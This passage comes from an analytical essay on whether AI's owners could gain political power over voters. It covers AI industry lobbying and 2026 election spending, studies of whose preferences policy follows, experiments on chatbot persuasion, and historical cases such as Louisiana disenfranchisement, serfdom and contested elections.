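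*Lobbying and Policy Change* (Baumgartner et al., 2009) followed 98 issues in Washington and found that the side with more resources had only a modest advantage. AI could make lobbying much cheaper by reading every bill in 50 state legislatures and drafting amendments to each. It could also be used to fake public opinion. In 2017, US regulators received about 22 million comments on internet rules, and New York's attorney general later found that nearly 18 million were fake. A campaign funded by broadband companies was responsible for 8.5 million of the fakes. Investigators could spot many of them because they repeated the same text, but a language model could word each comment differently. Tenants' groups and small charities could use the same tools to follow legislation, but the tools won't give them access to senators.

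Lawmakers also depend on outsiders for expertise. Alexander Hertel-Fernandez has shown that state legislators with little staff and short sessions are more likely to copy bills written by business groups. Governments' shortage of expertise is worse with AI because developers know much more than anyone else about their own systems and pay salaries that governments can't match. Britain's AI Security Institute employs its own researchers and tests some models before release, but it has mostly relied on companies to give it access voluntarily.

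Kulveit and colleagues worry, among other things, that legislators could use AI to fill gaps in their knowledge. A lawmaker might ask a chatbot to summarize the arguments for taxing the company that made it. The answer could be accurate and still leave out the best argument for the tax.

### Withholding investment or services

Charles Lindblom argued in *Politics and Markets* (1977) that business has a privileged position in democracies because governments depend on it for jobs and growth. If a new tax makes investment less profitable, firms invest less, unemployment rises and voters blame the government. Politicians who foresee this may never propose the tax, even if no executives conspire or make threats.

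States already compete for data centers with tax breaks. Virginia gave up about $930 million in sales tax on data centers in fiscal 2023 to attract and keep them. Owners have the most bargaining power before construction, because data centers can't move. Afterward, the state can raise taxes with less risk, at least until the company needs its next building or new chips.

A company can also threaten to stop serving a country. In February 2021, Facebook blocked news in Australia to protest a law that would make it pay publishers. It restored the news within days, after the government agreed to amend the law. In May 2023, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said the company might leave the European Union if it couldn't comply with planned AI rules, but withdrew the remark two days later.

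Such threats would carry more weight if hospitals, banks and ministries ran on AI and couldn't easily change suppliers. Competition limits the danger, because a government with several good suppliers can do without one. That is why the Pentagon could punish Anthropic. A smaller country that had built its public services around one foreign model would have far less freedom to act against its supplier.

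### Whose wishes policy follows

If these methods work, policy should follow the wishes of the rich more closely than those of other people. Martin Gilens and Benjamin Page tested this in *Testing Theories of American Politics* (2014). They used 1,779 survey questions, asked between 1981 and 2002, about whether people favored a particular change in federal policy. Gilens and his assistants checked whether each change happened within four years.

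For each question, Gilens estimated support among people with middle incomes and among the affluent, defined as those at the 90th income percentile (a household income of about $146,000 a year in 2012 dollars). He also counted the powerful interest groups on each side. He and Page then estimated how much each of the three mattered when the other two were neutral.

| Whose support varies | Chance of change with little support | Chance of change with strong support |
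| --- | --- | --- |
| Middle-income people | About 30% | About 30% |
| Affluent people | 18% | 45% |
| Interest groups | 16% | 47% |

Gilens and Page concluded that average citizens have little or no independent influence on policy, though they often got what they wanted when the affluent wanted it too. Any change was also difficult to pass, and even when 80 percent of the public wanted one, it happened only about 43 percent of the time. The preferences of average citizens, the affluent and interest groups together explained only about 7 percent of the variation in outcomes.

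The main difficulty is that middle-income and affluent people mostly agree, so it is hard to tell statistically which group the government responds to. Across the 1,779 questions, their levels of support have a correlation of 0.94, where 1 would be a perfect match. Bashir (2015) used simulated data to argue that the method underestimates the influence of the median citizen. Gilens and Page replied that his simulated data did not resemble theirs.

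*When do the Rich Win?*, by Branham, Soroka and Wlezien, looks only at whether affluent or middle-income people got their way on policy. Majorities of the two groups agreed on 1,594 policy questions and disagreed on 185. Where they disagreed, the affluent won 98 times and the middle-income group 87 times, a difference small enough to be due to chance. The affluent group's wins also did not always move policy to the right. For example, the affluent favored access to the abortion pill RU-486 when most middle-income people opposed it.

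That count slightly understates the advantage of the affluent. They wanted a change in 107 of the 185 disputes, and only about a third of the disputed proposals passed. If a proposal's chances had not depended on which group favored it, the affluent would have won about 87 times and the middle 98, the reverse of what happened. Branham and colleagues report that disputed changes passed 37 percent of the time when the affluent wanted them and 26 percent when the middle did. The count also gives a minor regulation the same weight as a large tax cut.

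Another objection concerns Gilens's earlier work, which analyzed only policies that one income group supported by at least 10 percentage points more than another. *How a Seemingly Innocuous and Intuitive Methodological Choice Confused a Generation of Research on Policy Responsiveness* (Enns, 2026) shows that this choice can hide a group's influence. The invented figures below show how, assuming equal numbers of policies in each cell.

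| Support among the poor | Passed, if the affluent liked it more | Passed, if the poor liked it more | Passed overall |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 30% | 40% | No such policies | 40% |
| 50% | 50% | 25% | 37.5% |
| 70% | No such policies | 35% | 35% |

In each of the middle columns, a policy is more likely to pass if more poor people support it, but in the last column, greater support from the poor appears to make passage less likely. Statisticians call this reversal Simpson's paradox. It doesn't directly affect the 2014 analysis, but Enns finds that the 2014 results depend heavily on an uncertain correction for errors in measuring opinion.

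Enns simulated a government that followed only the affluent, and even a corrected analysis made it look equally responsive to the poor. He concludes that policy responds to the public as a whole but that the data can't show which income group it follows. He does not claim that everyone has equal influence. In a blog post about the article, the statistician Andrew Gelman (2026) asked him whether the rich seem to rule anyway. Enns agreed that influence probably rises steeply toward the very top, but a household at the 90th percentile could be two schoolteachers and their children, so researchers can learn little about billionaires from its opinions.

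Other evidence suggests that party influences senators' votes more than constituents' income does. *The Party or the Purse?* (Lax, Phillips and Zelizer, 2019) examined 49 US Senate votes and found that earlier research had overstated the influence of the affluent. When the affluent disagreed with a senator's own party supporters, the senator usually voted with the party supporters. Across rich democracies, taxes and benefits have continued to match middle-class interests fairly well, even as pre-tax incomes have become more unequal.

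*The Insufficiency of “Democracy by Coincidence”*, Gilens's reply to an earlier article by Enns, draws a still-valid distinction between influencing policy and happening to like the result. If middle-income Americans usually get their way because they agree with people slightly richer than themselves, they can count on it only while that agreement lasts.

AI could separate the interests of high earners from those of the very wealthy. Someone at the 90th percentile of income today usually works for a living, and in the extreme scenario for 2030, professionals and office workers lose the most. The biggest winners would be the much smaller group who own most of the capital, and their views may be quite different. For a 2013 article, Benjamin Page, Larry Bartels and Jason Seawright interviewed 83 very wealthy people around Chicago. Only 23 percent thought the government should provide a decent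 standard of living for the unemployed, compared with 50 percent of the general public. The sample was small and local, but automation would make support for the unemployed a much more important issue.

### AI money in the 2026 elections

AI's owners have already entered politics on a large scale. *AI's Economy and Its Political and Institutional Consequences* (2026), a paper the American Political Science Association posted before peer review, argues that heavy spending on computing has concentrated capital and given technology companies a stronger interest in regulatory capture, or getting regulators to serve the industry they oversee. Meta spent about $26 million on federal lobbying in 2025, and OpenAI and Anthropic each spent about $3 million.

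The AI industry's largest campaign group is Leading the Future, a super PAC, which can spend unlimited sums on elections if it doesn't coordinate with candidates. It wants business-friendly national AI rules that would override stricter state laws. The group and its affiliates said they raised $125 million in the second half of 2025, according to NOTUS (2026). Federal filings showed only $50.8 million, according to Bloomberg Government's *Andreessen, Horowitz Fuel AI Industry’s $51 Million Midterm Haul* (2026). The higher figure may include pledges and money raised by nonprofits that file different reports. The investors Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz gave $12.5 million each, and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, was another major donor.

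Three Republicans supported by Leading the Future won March primaries in Texas and North Carolina, in districts where the Republican nominee was almost certain to win the seat, according to Axios' *OpenAI has good opening night in 2026 primary season* (2026). One of them, Jessica Steinmann, received $500,000 in support from the group and an endorsement from President Trump. Fox News reported that the group then promised $1.5 million to three candidates in similarly safe Republican districts in Georgia, Montana and Iowa.

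Brown (2026) reported for the Associated Press that the AI and cryptocurrency industries spent millions on Illinois's Democratic primaries and often lost. Guardrails Alliance (2026), a group that campaigns against the AI industry's influence, counted $1.43 million in spending by AI groups to support Jesse Jackson Jr., who lost, and $1.14 million to support Melissa Bean, who won.

By the summer, 25 of the 28 candidates backed by Leading the Future had won their primaries, two had not yet faced voters, and only Jackson had lost. That record is weak evidence of what the money achieved, since a group can win almost every race by supporting favorites. But the money can bring influence even if it doesn't change the result. A new member of Congress who remembers $500,000 of help, and knows the group could support an opponent next time, may be more willing to listen to it.

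The group's best-known target was Alex Bores, a New York state legislator who had sponsored an AI safety law and was running for Congress in Manhattan. He lost the Democratic primary in June to Micah Lasher. Axios' *AI money finds resistance on the campaign trail* (2026) cautions against treating the result as a simple victory for AI money. Lasher was a protégé of the retiring congressman. AI-aligned groups had also spent more supporting Bores ($4.16 million) than opposing him ($2.86 million) by May, according to Guardrails Alliance.

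Much of the support for Bores came from groups connected to Public First Action, which favors stricter AI rules and received $20 million from Anthropic in February 2026. Every other candidate Public First Action had supported by the summer had won. Axios' *Pro-AI super PAC keeps $31M ready for the midterms* (2026) reported that in July, Leading the Future still had $31 million available for the general election.

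The rivalry between Anthropic and Leading the Future gives voters some protection, because each side has reason to expose the other. But although they disagree about safety rules, they also share some interests. Both might oppose a large tax on AI companies, for example, and supporters of the tax would then have no AI fortune to fund them.

### State laws

The companies have had mixed results in state capitals, where most American AI legislation has passed.

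| Measure | Companies' positions | Result |
| --- | --- | --- |
| California's SB 1047 on catastrophic risks (2024) | Google, Meta and OpenAI opposed it; Anthropic cautiously favored the amended bill | The governor vetoed it |
| Federal ten-year ban on state AI laws (2025) | Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft lobbied for it; Anthropic's chief executive opposed it | The Senate rejected it by 99 votes to 1 |
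| Colorado's law on AI in hiring and lending | Technology companies lobbied to weaken or delay it | The legislature postponed it in August 2025 |
| California's SB 53 on safety reports (2025) | Anthropic endorsed it; Meta and OpenAI lobbied against it | It became law |
| New York's RAISE Act on AI safety (2025) | Industry groups fought the original; Anthropic and OpenAI supported the final version | It became law in a weaker form |

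Companies can gain from changes to a bill even when they can't stop it, as happened with the RAISE Act, which Bores sponsored. The legislature approved a version with fines of up to $30 million for repeated violations. Before signing it, Governor Kathy Hochul negotiated changes that brought the law closer to California's and cut the maximum fine to $3 million. In December 2025, Trump signed an executive order directing the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court, which gave the industry part of what the Senate had refused.

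None of these measures would take much money from AI's owners. *The Politics of Jobless Prosperity*, an essay from May 2026 based partly on a collection of state AI bills, finds that most of those bills concern matters such as child safety and the monitoring of workers. It identified no state or federal bill that prepares for mass unemployment. The companies' defeats therefore don't show that legislatures could defy them if hundreds of billions of dollars were at stake.

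### Changing what voters want

Wealthy owners might not need to override public opinion if they could change it. Owning a news outlet lets them do this to some extent. Stefano DellaVigna and Ethan Kaplan found in *The Fox News Effect* (2007) that Republicans gained 0.4 to 0.7 percentage points between 1996 and 2000 in towns where Fox News became available. Chatbots give their owners a similar opportunity. In May 2025, xAI's chatbot Grok started bringing up "white genocide" in South Africa in answers to unrelated questions, which xAI blamed on an unauthorized change to Grok's instructions. Users noticed at once because the answers were so strange, but they might not notice if a chatbot's answers slightly favored one party.

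*Polarization by Design* (Kunievsky, 2025) models what an elite would do as persuasion gets cheaper. The elite needs majority support for its policies but doesn't know which policy it will want next year. The elite can pay to shift public opinion, but large shifts cost disproportionately more than small ones.

Suppose the elite gains $100 million a year from getting the policy it wants. Shifting public opinion by 10 percentage points costs $25 million, and shifting it by 20 points costs $100 million. The elite's current policy has 70 percent support, but there is an even chance that the elite will want the opposite policy next year, which would require a 20-point shift. If it does nothing now, its expected cost is $50 million. If it first spends about $12 million to lower support to 63 percent, the later shift would cost about $42 million, and its total expected cost would be about $33 million.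 The elite therefore gains by weakening support for a policy it currently favors, because opinion is cheaper to reverse when the public is more evenly divided.

If AI made persuasion four times cheaper, the elite could afford to shift opinion by 40 points instead of 20. But if two opposed elites take turns in power, each has a reason to push opinion so far toward its own side that the other can't afford to reverse it. In the example, that takes more than 70 percent support at the original price and more than 90 percent at the lower one. Kunievsky finds that cheaper persuasion could make such a society either more or less divided.

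The model assumes that persuasion works and that citizens never grow suspicious or organize against whoever is persuading them. Still, it describes a loss of democratic control that Gilens and Page's method could not detect, because the elite would pay to shape public opinion and policy would then match it.

Experiments suggest that AI can change political views, but by less than the model's example requires. Hause Lin and colleagues, in *Persuading Voters Using Human–Artificial Intelligence Dialogues* (2025), had Americans talk with a chatbot that argued for one of the 2024 presidential candidates. The chatbot supporting Kamala Harris moved likely Trump voters about 3.9 points toward her on a 100-point scale, roughly four times the effect of video ads in earlier elections. In Canada and Poland, similar conversations moved opposing voters by about 10 points.

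Kobi Hackenburg and colleagues tested 19 AI models on nearly 77,000 people in Britain for *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational Artificial Intelligence* (2025). Tailoring arguments to each person added less than a point to their persuasive effect. Training models to persuade and instructing them to fill their arguments with facts both helped much more, but the most persuasive models also made more false claims. Persuasion training made even a small, freely available model about as persuasive as a leading commercial one, so the owners of the largest models may not be the only ones with this power.

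Participants in both studies had agreed to talk with a chatbot about politics. Most people avoid political ads when they can, and in a real campaign they would also hear from the other side. An elite would have the greatest advantage on issues nobody else was paying attention to, or if it controlled an assistant that people already consulted every day.

### Whether voters would push back

Despite the industry's resources, AI is unpopular in the United States. In a 2025 Pew Research Center survey, 50 percent of Americans were more concerned than excited about its growing use, and only 10 percent were more excited than concerned. Responses depend on how the question is framed, however. *AI's Economy and Its Political and Institutional Consequences* finds that a majority seems optimistic about AI's overall impact, even though many people fear for their jobs.

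Voters' dislike of AI has not yet made it a priority for them. *The Politics of Jobless Prosperity* cites a poll from the spring of 2026 in which at most 1 percent of respondents named AI as the country's most important issue. Opponents have had an effect locally, though, where a data center needs permission from a county board that answers to a few thousand residents. Data Center Watch, which tracks disputes over data centers, counted $64 billion of American projects that faced delays or cancellation amid local opposition between May 2024 and March 2025.

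Many of the people who worry about AI also use it. In early 2026, 30 percent of Democrats and 25 percent of Republicans reported frequent use, according to *The Politics of AI*, and differences in education explain most of the gap. Neither party is therefore likely to become simply hostile to AI. Citizens can also use it to follow a city budget, check a politician's claim or appeal a denied benefit. This makes them better informed, but it doesn't give them a way to punish a government that ignores them. Most of them also rely on models from a few companies.

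Job losses could make voters much more assertive. *The Politics of Jobless Prosperity* predicts a serious backlash if unemployment rises by at least two percentage points and the public blames AI. Past elections suggest that each additional point of unemployment lowers the vote share of the president's party by about one point, enough to decide a close election. People also react when friends and neighbors lose work, so the backlash could spread far beyond the unemployed. The essay predicts that voters would demand bans on AI in some industries and much higher taxes than AI companies have proposed.

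Boix's *AI and the Economic and Informational Foundations of Democracy* (2021) gives a similar reason for optimism about rich democracies. Parties that want to win elections have to respond to people the economy has hurt, as they did when they built welfare states. In *AI's economic peril to democracy*, Bell and Korinek (2024) instead fear a cycle in which inequality gives the rich more political influence and weakened democracies then do less to reduce it. They think a sudden shock could speed up this cycle, whereas *The Politics of Jobless Prosperity* predicts that such a shock would rouse voters.

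Wealthy owners could gain political influence, and voters could push back, depending on how workers lose ground. In the extreme scenario for 2030, unemployment reaches 11.9 percent, which politicians would find hard to ignore. In the middle scenario it reaches only 4.6 percent, but labor's share of income still falls. Owners would become richer and more influential without the layoffs that might provoke a backlash. A slow change may therefore be more dangerous to voters than a fast one, at least while elections still work.

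Past backlashes also relied on more than votes. *The Politics of Jobless Prosperity* lists sit-down strikes among the pressures behind Franklin Roosevelt's New Deal. In the winter of 1936–37, workers occupied General Motors plants in Flint, Michigan, for 44 days. The company couldn't make cars while they were inside, which forced it to recognize their union. Accountants who lost their jobs to AI would have no plant to occupy, but they could still elect a county board that refused to approve new data centers.

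## Whether voters can keep power without economic or military weight

A county board can stop a data center only if the company, the courts and the police accept its decision. According to premise 3 of the argument about AI, they accept voters' decisions because political power follows economic and military importance. According to premise 4, voters' formal rights will not last once voters lose that importance. History allows a rough test of both premises. Some groups did essential work but had no political power, while others won or kept the vote although they seemed to have little to bargain with.

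### Essential workers without rights

In 1860, about four million enslaved people lived in the American South. They grew most of the cotton that made up more than half of the country's exports, yet they could not vote or leave. Their numbers even added to their owners' power, because the Constitution counted three fifths of them toward each state's seats in the House of Representatives.

The economist Evsey Domar argued in 1970 that slavery and serfdom are most likely where workers are scarce. Suppose a peasant can grow 10 sacks of grain a year on free land at the frontier. A landowner who wants to hire him has to offer about 10 sacks, which leaves no profit. If the law forbids the peasant to leave, the landowner can pay him 4 sacks and keep 6. Where land is scarce and workers are plentiful, wages may fall to 4 sacks anyway, so the landowner doesn't need serfs.

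The Black Death killed between a third and a half of Europe's people from 1346 to 1353 and made workers scarce. Serfdom then became harsher in eastern Europe, as Domar would expect. Poland restricted peasants' right to leave their villages in 1496, and Russia bound them to the land permanently in 1649. But serfdom declined in western Europe. England's rulers tried to hold down wages by law in 1351, but many workers left for employers who paid more, and serfdom had almost disappeared there by 1500.

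Acemoglu and Wolitzky (2011), in *The Economics of Labor Coercion*, show how the same shortage of workers could either increase or reduce coercion. In their model, employers can spend money on guards, weapons or friendly courts to make it harder for workers to leave. Employers gain most from force when a worker's output is worth much more than the worker could earn elsewhere, and a shortage raises both amounts. Suppose a serf's harvest is worth 10 before the plague and he could earn 4 in a town, a difference of 6. If the plague raises the harvest's value to 12 and the town wage to 9, the difference falls to 3 and lords use less force. If the harvest's value rises to 14 and the town wage only to 5, the difference grows to 9 and lords use more force.

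Western Europe had many towns where a runaway serf could find work. Eastern towns were fewer and weaker, and western demand kept up the price of eastern grain. Acemoglu and Wolitzky offer this as a plausible explanation but don't test it. *Contagious Coercion* (2023), a study of plagues in the Baltic region, gives it some support. It finds that labor scarcity substantially increased coercion there, especially where serfs had few alternatives. The historian Robert Brenner emphasized organization more. In his account, western villagers had long experience of bargaining with lords as a group, while eastern villages were newer and less united.

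In Acemoglu and Wolitzky's model, a coerced worker is also worse off under a more productive employer, who gains more from each hour of effort and therefore uses more force. Such workers may therefore have reason to sabotage their employer's equipment. These cases show the opposite of the relationship in Premise 3, because workers had less freedom when their employer needed them more.

Even the western peasants who escaped serfdom gained only higher wages and the right to move, not political power. In 1430, when labor was still scarce, the English parliament restricted voting in the counties to men with land worth at least 40 shillings a year. Most farmworkers did not get the vote for more than four centuries.

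Although being needed can lead to bondage, Von Knebel (2025) suggests in *When We Are No Longer Needed* that people would not be safer if nobody needed their work, because irrelevance is harder to fight than exploitation. A serf could hurt his lord by working slowly or running away, but an owner of robots would not be hurt if people did the same.

### Black voters in Louisiana

Black men in Louisiana lost the vote in stages after federal troops left in April 1877, although plantations still depended on their work. The table's 1898 figures come from *The Louisiana Story*. The rest come from *United States v. State of Louisiana* (1963), in which the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Louisiana ruled against the state's voter tests.

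| | Black registered voters | White registered voters |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1867 | 84,527 | 45,189 |
| 1888 | 127,923 | 126,884 |
| January 1897 | 130,344 | 164,088 |
| January 1898 | 12,902 | 74,133 |
| March 1900 | 5,320 | 125,437 |

Black men kept their formal rights for about two decades after the troops left. The state's 1879 constitution explicitly protected those rights, possibly because white leaders feared that the federal government would intervene again. They had less reason to fear this after 1890, when a bill for federal oversight of elections failed in Congress. The Jesuit Social Research Institute argues that the bill's defeat made the suppression of Black votes inevitable.

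Louisiana's ruling Democrats still needed a strong enough motive to disenfranchise Black voters. In 1896, Republicans joined forces against them with the Populists, a party of discontented farmers, and Black votes were decisive in many parishes (Louisiana's counties). The Democrats responded with a constitutional convention in February 1898, whose president said its purpose was to let white men vote and stop Black men from voting. The new constitution required voters to be able to read and write or to own property worth $300. A "grandfather clause" exempted men who could vote at the start of 1867, along with their sons and grandsons.

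By January 1898, before the convention met, nine tenths of Black voters had already disappeared from the rolls, though the court attributes the collapse of Black registration to this clause. An 1896 law had required everyone to register again. White registration also fell by more than half, and some men of both races may have put off registering because no major election was near. Most of the white voters had returned by 1900, but Black registration kept falling, to 730 by 1910 and, according to 64 Parishes, an encyclopedia of Louisiana, to 598 in 1922.

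The earlier figures probably overstate how much political power Black voters had. In 1896, Governor Murphy Foster ran for reelection on a white supremacist platform and won his largest majorities in the parishes with the most registered Black voters. Fraud and intimidation explain this better than those voters' preferences do.

Plantation workers did try to use their economic importance. In November 1887, about 10,000 sugar workers, most of them Black, went on strike for better pay. They struck during the harvest, when a hard freeze could ruin the crop. The governor sent in the militia. White vigilantes in the town of Thibodaux then killed at least 30 people and perhaps many more, and the strike collapsed. The planters needed the workers but had enough armed support to force them back to the fields.

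Because the convention divided seats by total population, Black residents who couldn't vote added to the power of white voters in mostly Black parishes, as under slavery. Later officials could also keep Black people from voting without mentioning race. From 1921, registrars could ask applicants to interpret a section of the state or federal constitution and reject any answer they disliked. Many parishes didn't use this power until the 1950s, after Black registration had begun to recover. *Suppressing Black Votes* (Keele, Cubbison and White, 2021) found that the test cut Black registration by nearly 30 percentage points in parishes that used it, with little effect on white registration.

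Black Southerners regained the vote when planters needed their labor much less than before. By 1965, machines picked most of the South's cotton. That year, Congress passed the Voting Rights Act, which sent federal officials to register voters. In Mississippi, Black registration rose from about 7 percent to about 60 percent within a few years. Black Southerners had other leverage by then. Boycotts and sit-ins had made segregation expensive, and millions of Black people had moved to northern cities, where politicians wanted their votes. But the timing is hard to reconcile with the idea that political power simply follows economic importance.

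### Voters with little to bargain with

Women gained the right to vote in national elections in New Zealand in 1893, Australia in 1902 (though most Aboriginal people could not vote), Finland in 1906 and Norway in 1913. None of these countries expected women to fight. In New Zealand, nearly 32,000 women, about a quarter of the adult women of European descent, signed the 1893 petition for the vote. The upper house then passed the suffrage bill by 20 votes to 18, after two opponents switched sides to embarrass the premier, who had been trying to defeat it.

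Dawn Teele argues in *Forging the Franchise* (2018) that politicians were most likely to enfranchise women when elections were close, women had organized, and a party expected to gain from their votes. But when Wyoming enfranchised women in 1869, some legislators hoped instead to attract settlers, since it had about six men for every woman. Giving so few women the vote also did little to change who would win elections.

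But women had always done essential work. On October 24, 1975, about 90 percent of Icelandic women stopped their paid work and housework for a day, and much of the country came to a halt. Earlier generations of women could hardly have organized such a strike, so they had little leverage despite their economic importance. Their victories before 1914 show that a group can win the vote without threatening anyone if politicians compete for its support, but not what would happen to a group whose work nobody needed.

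White men in the early United States are a similar case. Facing South (2002) explains that states liberalized their voting laws before factory and farm laborers were numerous enough to matter much in politics. Their small numbers probably made the reform seem less dangerous to existing voters. Many of the new voters also owned farms or tools, and most had to serve in a militia, so they had some leverage.

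Pensioners more closely resemble a population without work. In July 2024, Britain's new Labour government announced that only the poorest pensioners would keep a winter fuel payment of £200 to £300, ending it for about 10 million people. Retired people could not strike but could vote, and Labour did badly in local elections the following May. In June 2025, the government restored the payment for pensioners with incomes up to £35,000, which covered about three quarters of them.

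British pensioners have votes, but they also own a large share of the country's homes and savings. Like American pensioners, they have allies who work and pay taxes, since most younger voters expect to draw a pension one day.

Greek pensioners and workers together could not prevent deep pension cuts during the country's debt crisis. In July 2015, 61 percent of voters rejected the terms foreign creditors had demanded for more loans. The government accepted similar or harsher terms about a week later because Greek banks would otherwise have run out of money. Greece remained a democracy throughout, but its voters had little they could withhold from creditors whose loans the country needed.

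People without jobs can also put pressure on a government outside elections. In January 2005, the Russian government replaced pensioners' free bus travel and other benefits with small cash payments. Thousands of pensioners blocked roads, and the government increased pensions and restored some of the benefits. The pensioners could block roads partly because police were reluctant to beat elderly people in front of cameras, a protection they might lose if machines replaced the police.

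Democracies have sometimes denied the vote to people who depended on the state. Britain barred people who received poor relief from voting until 1918, and Sweden did so until 1945. Louisiana's 1845 constitution excluded paupers and also soldiers, although premise 3 implies that soldiers would have the vote. Rich democracies have since mostly dropped such rules. This is evidence against premise 4, because governments gave dependent people the vote and have let them keep it for generations. But these people were always outnumbered by voters who worked, and full automation would leave dependent voters without working allies.

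### Why rulers accept defeat

A president who loses an election could try to stay in office. In *The Political Foundations of Democracy and the Rule of Law* (1997), the political scientist Barry Weingast explains how fear of a united public can stop him. Suppose a ruler can take 3 each from farmers and townspeople. A group loses 1 by resisting, and resistance succeeds only if both groups resist. If the ruler robs both groups and each expects the other to resist, both gain by resisting. If he robs only the farmers, the townspeople save 1 by staying home, and the farmers can't stop him alone.

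The townspeople have reason to help anyway if the ruler could rob them next. If he would otherwise rob each group every second year, each would lose an average of 1.5 a year for as long as he ruled, which adds up to much more than it would lose by resisting once. And if the ruler knows that both groups would resist any theft, he doesn't try, so neither group has to resist.

To cooperate in this way, the groups have to agree beforehand on what counts as an abuse. Weingast sees creating this agreement as an important function of constitutions. People can disagree for years about whether a tax is unjust, but they can easily tell whether a president has stayed past the end of his term. A ruler who wants to escape punishment will try to divide the groups, for example by persuading one that the other deserves to lose its rights.

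In *Self-Enforcing Democracy* (2011), James Fearon explains why regular elections are especially useful for this purpose. Someone unhappy with the government may not know how many others feel the same, and protesting alone is dangerous. If the ruler cancels an election or rigs it openly, everyone learns of it at the same time and knows that others have too, so protesters no longer have to guess when to act. Subtle fraud is a greater danger because people may not agree that it happened.

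Disputed elections in Serbia and Belarus both brought people together in protest, but only in Serbia did the protesters make it impossible for the ruler to stay in power. Slobodan Milošević refused to accept his defeat in Serbia's presidential election of September 2000. Workers went on strike at the Kolubara coal mines, which fueled much of the country's electricity, and police sent to break the strike gave way when thousands of supporters arrived. On October 5, a huge crowd took over the parliament building in Belgrade while most of the police stood aside, and Milošević conceded the next day. In Belarus, Alexander Lukashenko claimed about 80 percent of the vote in August 2020. Hundreds of thousands of people protested, and workers at several state factories went on strike. But the security forces remained loyal and arrested more than 30,000 people over the following months, and Lukashenko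 stayed in power. Neither country was a full democracy before its election.

A simple calculation shows how automation could undermine this protection. Suppose staying in office is worth 100 to a defeated president, leaving peacefully is worth 30, and being overthrown is worth −50 because he would go to prison. If resistance would succeed with probability s, cheating pays when:

100 − 150s > 30

He therefore leaves if resistance has at least a 47 percent chance of success. If loyal machines cut that chance to 5 percent, his expected payoff from cheating is 92.5. Even if everyone recognizes the fraud and agrees to resist it, he can ignore them because they are unlikely to succeed.

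Making defeat less painful would also help, an idea Adam Przeworski develops in *Democracy as an Equilibrium* (2005). A party that expects to win again has less reason to risk a fight, and in a rich country even the losers live well. If leaving office peacefully were worth 80 to the president, a 13 percent chance of successful resistance would be enough to make him go. With a 5 percent chance, leaving would have to be worth at least 92.5, almost as much as winning. The protection that comes from making defeat bearable doesn't depend on strikes. It could become stronger if AI made everyone richer, or weaker if the winners could use AI to make sure they never lost again.

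In established democracies, officials usually enforce an election result before anyone needs to protest. In January 2021, President Trump asked Georgia's secretary of state, Brad Raffensperger, to "find" enough votes to reverse his defeat there. Raffensperger, also a Republican, refused, and courts rejected dozens of lawsuits against the results. Ordinary citizens did not have to strike, but other people had to obey the officials and judges, and some officials may have followed the law partly because they feared prison. If AI systems counted the votes and carried out court orders, the result would depend on whose instructions those systems followed.

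### How elites can offset the vote

Rulers can also leave elections in place and make them matter less. Acemoglu and Robinson (2008), in *Persistence of Power, Elites, and Institutions*, model an elite that spends money on actual power, such as bribes, control of political parties or armed gangs. The elite gets its way when:

fMx ≥ w + v

The elite has M members, each of whom spends x, and each unit of spending buys f units of power. Citizens have actual power w, which varies with how well they happen to be organized that year, and the vote gives them extra power v.

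Citizens could spend money on power too, but each has little reason to. Suppose there are 10,000 citizens and 100 members of the elite. A law that holds down wages costs each citizen 1, or 10,000 in total. A fifth of that is wasted, and the rest goes to the elite, who gain 80 each. No citizen would spend more than 1 to fight the law, but a member of the elite might spend 20 or 30 to get it passed.

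Now suppose f is 1 and each member of the elite spends 3 under a dictatorship. The elite gets its way whenever w is 300 or less. If democracy then gives citizens an extra 200 units of power, each member of the elite raises their spending to 5, and the elite still gets its way whenever w is 300 or less. Acemoglu and Robinson call this result invariance. The country has become a democracy, but economic policy follows the elite's wishes as often as before. They illustrate it with the American South, where, after slavery ended, landowners kept wages low with violence and laws that barred workers from leaving.

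In the model, the elite fully offsets voters' formal power only under special assumptions, such as that money buys as much power in a democracy as in a dictatorship. If bribery is harder under democracy, citizens gain some power from the vote, though less than they hold by law. A modest increase in voters' formal power can also backfire, because it gives the elite more reason to fight democracy. The Louisiana Democrats' reaction to the 1896 election fits this prediction, although Acemoglu and Robinson don't test their model on it.

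A very large advantage for voters can have the opposite effect. If citizens would win even in their weakest year against an elite that spent nothing, the elite may give up and democracy can become permanent. Suppose w can fall as low as −250, meaning that the elite could prevail without spending anything. The vote would then have to be worth more than 250 to meet this condition. Even then, democracy may not be permanent, because members of the elite may keep fighting if they expect one another to.

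In the model, if automation reduced citizens' actual power by 100 units in every kind of year, each member of the elite could spend 1 less and the elite would still get its way as often as before. At first, then, citizens' loss of leverage would save the elite money without giving it more control. If citizens lost 600 units, the elite would get its way more often even if it spent nothing. Citizens' power would also fall to −850 in their weakest year, so the vote would have to be worth more than 850 to make democracy permanent.

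AI could also strengthen the elite's control in two other ways and weaken it in a third. If there were fewer owners, each would gain more from control and they could act together more easily. AI that made persuasion or lobbying cheaper would raise f. But owners of automated factories would have no wages to hold down, which would remove the elite's main motive in the original model. Acemoglu and Robinson find that citizens are more likely to get their way when the elite has less to gain from controlling them. This could help explain why planters with cotton-picking machines gave up their control over Black workers more easily than their grandfathers had. AI's owners would still want to avoid taxes, though, and could gain much more from that than earlier elites gained from holding down wages.

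In a second version of the model, ending democracy takes more power than influencing economic policy. An elite may then be strong enough to set taxes but not to cancel elections, a situation Acemoglu and Robinson call captured democracy. Under certain assumptions, the elite gets the economic policies it wants even more often than under dictatorship, because it spends heavily in the hope of ending elections. Citizens may still prefer captured democracy to dictatorship if it gives them public services they value. This form of hollowing out could last a long time.

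To prevent it, Acemoglu and Robinson suggest combining the vote with reforms that make money less useful in politics or reduce what the elite can gain. These might include limits on campaign spending or stronger protection for voters against threats. Each reform still needs enforcement, and in the model citizens can pass them only if they have enough power in some year.

### What predicts whether democracies survive

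In *Modernization* (1997), Przeworski and Fernando Limongi studied 135 countries between 1950 and 1990. They found little evidence that dictatorships became democratic because they grew richer, but they did find that democracies survived much longer in rich countries. A democracy with an income below $1,000 per person, in 1985 dollars, had about a one-in-eight chance of breaking down each year. No democracy broke down above $6,055, Argentina's income shortly before its 1976 coup, although 32 democracies spent a combined 736 years above that level.

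That record is impressive but doesn't prove that rich democracies are completely safe. If the risk of a breakdown were 0.4 percent each year, independent of other years, there would still be about a 5 percent chance of seeing none in 736 years. At that rate, a given democracy would have a one-in-three chance of breaking down within a century.

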